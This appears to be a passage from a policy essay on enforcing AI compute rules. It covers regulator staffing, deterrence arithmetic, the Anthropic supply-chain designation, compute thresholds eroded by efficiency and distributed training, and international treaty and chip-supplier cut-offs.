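The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the European Commission's powers took effect in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The New York Times counted about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

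Suppose a thorough evaluation of a model takes six people two months. If the 36 people did nothing else, they could complete 36 evaluations a year. But they also have to read companies' answers to the office's requests, which went to more than 30 companies in August alone.

According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), the EU AI Act has 36 officials, and a team that small is likely to act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. There would then be no random audits to make a violation risky even when nobody complains. The article also reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number of officials to 160 by 2030.

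Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the act. Both can be true if the notice came after the post.

The American export-control agency has more people and a much wider task. In Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that its enforcement unit had 299 positions, a budget of $122 million and 25 officials stationed abroad. He said they had "more cases and leads than they can handle". Kessler was asking for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad, so he had reason to stress the shortage.

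The bureau's funding history supports him, though. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the whole agency grew only from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, although the first controls on AI chips date from 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security requested $303 million for the 2026 fiscal year in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress provided $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), and the agency then requested $450 million for 2027. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million of that, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

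The bureau's workload is also growing. The November rule made it responsible for certain foreign data centres that rent out computing power, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, much faster than its staff. In the deterrence formula, F has risen steeply while p probably hasn't. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training for exporters has slowed, which is likely to produce more honest mistakes for the same investigators to handle.

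Older safety regulators are far larger:

| Regulator | Staff | What it oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office's evaluation unit | 36 | Developers of general-purpose models |
| Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement unit | 299 positions | Exports of all controlled American goods, not only chips |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,606 requested for 2027 | About 95 power reactors, fuel plants and radioactive materials |
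| FAA's aviation safety organisation | 7,477 | 1,312 manufacturers, 7,066 air operators and 308,793 aircraft |

The nuclear figure comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), and the aviation figures come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*.

The AI Office and the FAA each have about one employee for every firm they oversee. But FAA inspectors apply standards that took decades to develop, and 8,452 outside designees do some of the examinations and certification for them.

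Nuclear power is a closer comparison because it involves a small number of complex operations that could harm people far away. The commission has about 27 employees per reactor, or nearly 14 if half of them work on other things. Overseeing a dozen frontier developers at that lower ratio would take about 165 people, close to the number the think tanks asked for.

A bigger budget doesn't guarantee more staff. The FAA hired 338 safety inspectors in the 2025 fiscal year and lost 424, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. An AI regulator must also compete for specialists with the companies it oversees, which can pay several times as much. For now, regulators in Brussels and Washington have enough people to pursue a few prominent cases, but not enough for routine checks.

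### Governments that need the companies

A well-staffed regulator may still not want to act, because governments depend on the companies they police. The American government takes 25 percent of the proceeds when Nvidia sells H200 chips to China, so officials who refuse a licence on security grounds now also turn down revenue. Every $1 billion of sales brings in $250 million, more than the export-control agency's budget for 2026.

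Armed forces depend on AI developers too. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In Europe, the worry is more about falling behind. According to Uuk, the New York Times reported that the Commission's leaders hadn't decided whether to regulate more strictly, because Europe alone might suffer the economic and geopolitical consequences.

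Companies can also spend money to influence the politicians who write the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favour safety rules had become major funders, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

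This dependence weakens a threat to cut off compute, because a developer will discount a penalty that it doesn't expect officials to impose. In the earlier example, a $1.5 billion fine and a $1 billion suspension together deterred a violation worth $500 million if the chance of being caught was above 20 percent. If the developer sees only a one-in-ten chance that officials would go through with the suspension, it adds just $100 million to the expected penalty. The chance of being caught must then be above 31 percent to deter the violation, which is only slightly lower than the 33 percent needed with the fine alone.

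A milder measure can be a stronger deterrent if officials are more likely to use it. Suppose the regulator threatens only to shrink the developer's training cluster, which would cost the developer $400 million, and the developer sees a 50 percent chance of that happening if it is caught. The threat then adds $200 million to the expected penalty, and the chance of being caught need only exceed 29 percent to deter the developer. Governments can also reduce their dependence on any one developer by buying from several, so that suspending one doesn't disable a ministry.

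Governments sometimes act against AI companies they depend on. California collects a great deal of tax from AI companies and their employees, but it has sued OpenAI. The Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic even though the military was using its models, but that dispute was over what the military could do with the models, not over a breach of safety rules. No government is known to have cut off a leading domestic developer's compute for breaking a safety rule, so developers have little reason to expect it.

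### Searches, privacy and trade secrets

To monitor compute, a regulator has to collect information that companies and their customers consider private. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would do the checking, how they would protect the information, and whether collecting it would break the law.

Their main precedent is the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. The FBI wanted Apple to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused and went to court. Before a judge could decide, the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone, so American courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to help. A chipmaker ordered to report on its customers could raise much the same objection.

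The law on business records is clearer. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. A law that gave officials instant access to a compute provider's customer records would probably have the same defect. Courts accept looser inspection rules for "closely regulated" industries, but the Supreme Court said in the same case that it had recognised only four, including firearms dealers and mines.

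A duty to report very large customers, with a right to contest further demands, should be easier to defend. It would also affect few people, since hardly anyone rents thousands of chips.

Bernabei and colleagues suggest that on-chip monitoring collect only limited information, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether a run passed a threshold, and not the training data. The threshold check would reveal little, but the weights are a developer's most valuable secret, and anyone who stole the snapshots from a regulator would have the model. Storing the fingerprints in Shavit's scheme would be much safer.

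Their conclusion that the main obstacle is political, not technological, was too optimistic about the technology. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the methods a treaty would need most were the least developed, and that perfect privacy and perfect verification are "fundamentally in tension".

### The designation of Anthropic

Excluding a company can lead to a dispute about the government's motives, as in the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

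Courts reached different results under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

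The government has a serious argument, because a military can choose its suppliers and has reason to worry about one that could change or disable its software during a war. But a label meant for untrustworthy suppliers is a harsh response to a disagreement over contract terms, and the timing made it natural to suspect retaliation. The appeals ruling also conflicts awkwardly with safety rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, but the court treated a similar kind of control as a danger.

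A law on compute cut-offs would be easier to defend if it listed the violations that justify a cut-off and gave the decision to an agency that isn't itself a customer of the developer. Officials should have to explain in writing what the developer did and whether they have treated other companies the same way. The developer should also get a quick hearing before a judge, because it can't recover lost computing time.

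American export controls would be a poor model in this respect. Officials can put a company on the Entity List without warning. The company can ask the officials who run the list to remove it, but Congress has exempted such decisions from most ordinary court review. This arrangement may be tolerable for foreign buyers in matters of national security, but it would give officials far too much power over a domestic company.

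### Concentrated power

Even a fair procedure leaves a few officials in control of a resource that a growing part of the economy needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several ways in which this could go wrong:

- Large developers could shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.
- Officials could suppress academic research or models with published weights.
- An oppressive government could use a chip registry to find and disable its opponents' computers.

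Countries that host no chips or large data centres would have little say in enforcement, because the power lies with the states that do.

Most proposed safeguards narrow the power to cut off compute, for example with high thresholds, or divide it among providers, regulators, courts and sometimes several governments. Each has a drawback, since a high threshold misses small but dangerous models and every extra approval takes time. A regulator could also publish how many cut-offs it ordered, against whom and on what grounds, which would take almost no effort.

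Europe comes fairly close to meeting this condition. The AI Act gives companies notice, access to the Commission's file and an appeal to the Court of Justice, although it contains no power to cut off compute. The United States has no federal statute for frontier AI safety, so officials there rely on laws written for other purposes. Some of those laws give companies only weak safeguards.

### Training with less compute

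A compute threshold is useful only as long as the amount of compute indicates what a model can do, and more efficient methods weaken that link every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows what this would mean for an ability that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

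| Compute halves every | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Falls below the European threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ | 17 months |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 27 months |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |

This has already happened at the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, outperformed the original GPT-4 on common tests. Its training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, so it was well below the threshold that GPT-4 exceeded.

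People who agree on this trend still disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to supervise the leading developers, whose training runs keep growing. But if the aim is to control a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as methods improve, and it would then cover more and more harmless work. The same paper cites Puri's warning that a threshold low enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt many academic and business uses.

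Regulators could avoid some of this by revising thresholds often. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler suggest doing so as often as every couple of months. One draft treaty provides for a meeting at least once a year. Few legislatures could keep to the faster schedule, so most would have to delegate the decision to an agency.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while the "performance effect" lets the biggest spenders reach higher performance with the same money. Oversight of the biggest spenders should therefore reveal most new dangers before they arise among other developers, unless performance reaches a ceiling and the others catch up. Governments could prepare in the interval, for example by using the leading models to find software flaws before attackers can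 exploit them with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biotechnology, attackers may have the advantage even with such preparation.

Developers can also build on an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. In distillation, a small model is trained on the answers of a large one. A developer could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled version that falls below it. An order under the FRONTIER Act would also apply to later models trained largely on the outputs of the model it covers, which is a sensible way to close this gap.

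### Training across distant sites

Training frontier models has depended on thousands of closely connected chips, but new methods need much less communication between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training used a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on several continents. The computers training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

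These runs are still small. INTELLECT-1 was trained on about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which implies roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than 1 percent of the European threshold and less than a thousandth of the Californian one. It is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest runs.

How hard it is to stop a training run spread over several sites depends on who owns them. If one company uses five of its own data centres, each site is harder to notice, but a regulator can still order the company to stop. If it rents from five providers, the regulator has to find all five and act on the same day. If hundreds of volunteers in different countries contribute chips, nobody can switch off the run, and a regulator could at best identify the organisers. The third case would weaken compute cut-offs the most, but it is also the furthest from producing a frontier model.

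### Compute after training

Training thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses when it answers. The model can use this compute to work through a problem at length, or to try it many times and pick the best result.

A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it produces, so a plain answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model instead makes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the answer takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times as much. The training compute is the same in both cases, although on a hard problem the second answer may be far better.

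This makes thresholds less effective but compute cut-offs more effective. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation would need about 83 minutes for the longer answer, so a company that wanted a million such answers a day would need nearly 58,000 chips. A developer that lost most of its chips would keep the model but couldn't use it at full strength on many problems at once, and someone who stole the model would face the same limit without enough chips. Cut-offs are much less useful when a single good answer is enough to cause harm.

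For now, compute still works as a first screen, but regulators increasingly need tests of the model itself.

### Violators abroad

The AI Act covers foreign developers that sell in the European Union, and the Commission can bar their models from the EU market. This threat is effective against a company with many European customers. A developer with no European business has little to lose, and if it published its model's weights, Europeans could still download them from elsewhere. The United States has power over more foreign developers, because most advanced chips depend on American technology. But it can't arrest people in countries that won't extradite them, and some of the defendants in the Super Micro case are still at large.

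Cooperation between regulators would help, but governments disagree about whether it is needed. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that twenty other countries have signed the initiative and the EU supports it, while the American government opposes international regulation and President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". Allies can also be suspicious of each other's rules. According to Bernabei and colleagues, a French government commission said Biden's executive order on AI would reinforce American dominance by slowing other countries' progress.

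### Treaties and supplier cut-offs

Treaty proposals try to solve the problem of reach by making governments responsible for developers on their territory. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would require audits of models above a compute threshold and of their developers' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

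One of the stricter proposals, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The upper limit is only slightly above the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and the largest runs have since passed 10²⁶. Countries that signed such a treaty today would have to give up their best models or exempt them.

In these plans, inspections, chip registries and intelligence show whether a country has broken the agreement. If it has, the countries that make chips or chipmaking machines can stop supplying it. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed that an international body certify countries' oversight of AI, and that member states refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries or import products made with their AI. Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is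 modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries accept inspections and gain access to civilian nuclear technology.

Cutting off new advanced chips requires cooperation from fewer countries than most trade sanctions do. When many countries sell a product, such as oil, one that refuses to join the sanctions can keep the target supplied. Advanced chips depend on a chain of companies that are almost all hard to replace, so a refusal by Taiwan or the Netherlands alone could stop most new production for the target. Finished chips lack this protection because any country that has them can resell them. A cut-off also works badly against the supplier states themselves, since no coalition is likely to cut off the United States and China is building its own industry.

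International controls can also take years to set up. The United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, but the International Atomic Energy Agency began work only in 1957. Bernabei and colleagues doubt that governments have that long for AI.

### When a state breaks the rules

A domestic fine depends on a court that can order a company to pay and seize its assets if it refuses. States have no such authority above them unless they have agreed to one. The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto them, as can Russia, Britain and France.

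Sanctions also harm the countries that impose them. A country that stops selling chips reduces its own companies' revenue, whereas a government that fines a company collects money. The target may also retaliate by withholding other goods, as China did with rare earth metals in 2025. The expected penalty therefore depends on how much harm the countries imposing sanctions will accept, and a violator can try to divide them by offering some of them better terms.

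International enforcement is slow even when most countries agree. Iran's secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose its first sanctions until December 2006. A government would need only a few months to complete a forbidden training run.

Supplier cut-offs can slow a determined state without reversing what it has done. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. India's nuclear programme lost much of its outside help but continued, and India tested more weapons in 1998. In 2008 the group exempted India from its controls because the United States wanted India as a partner.
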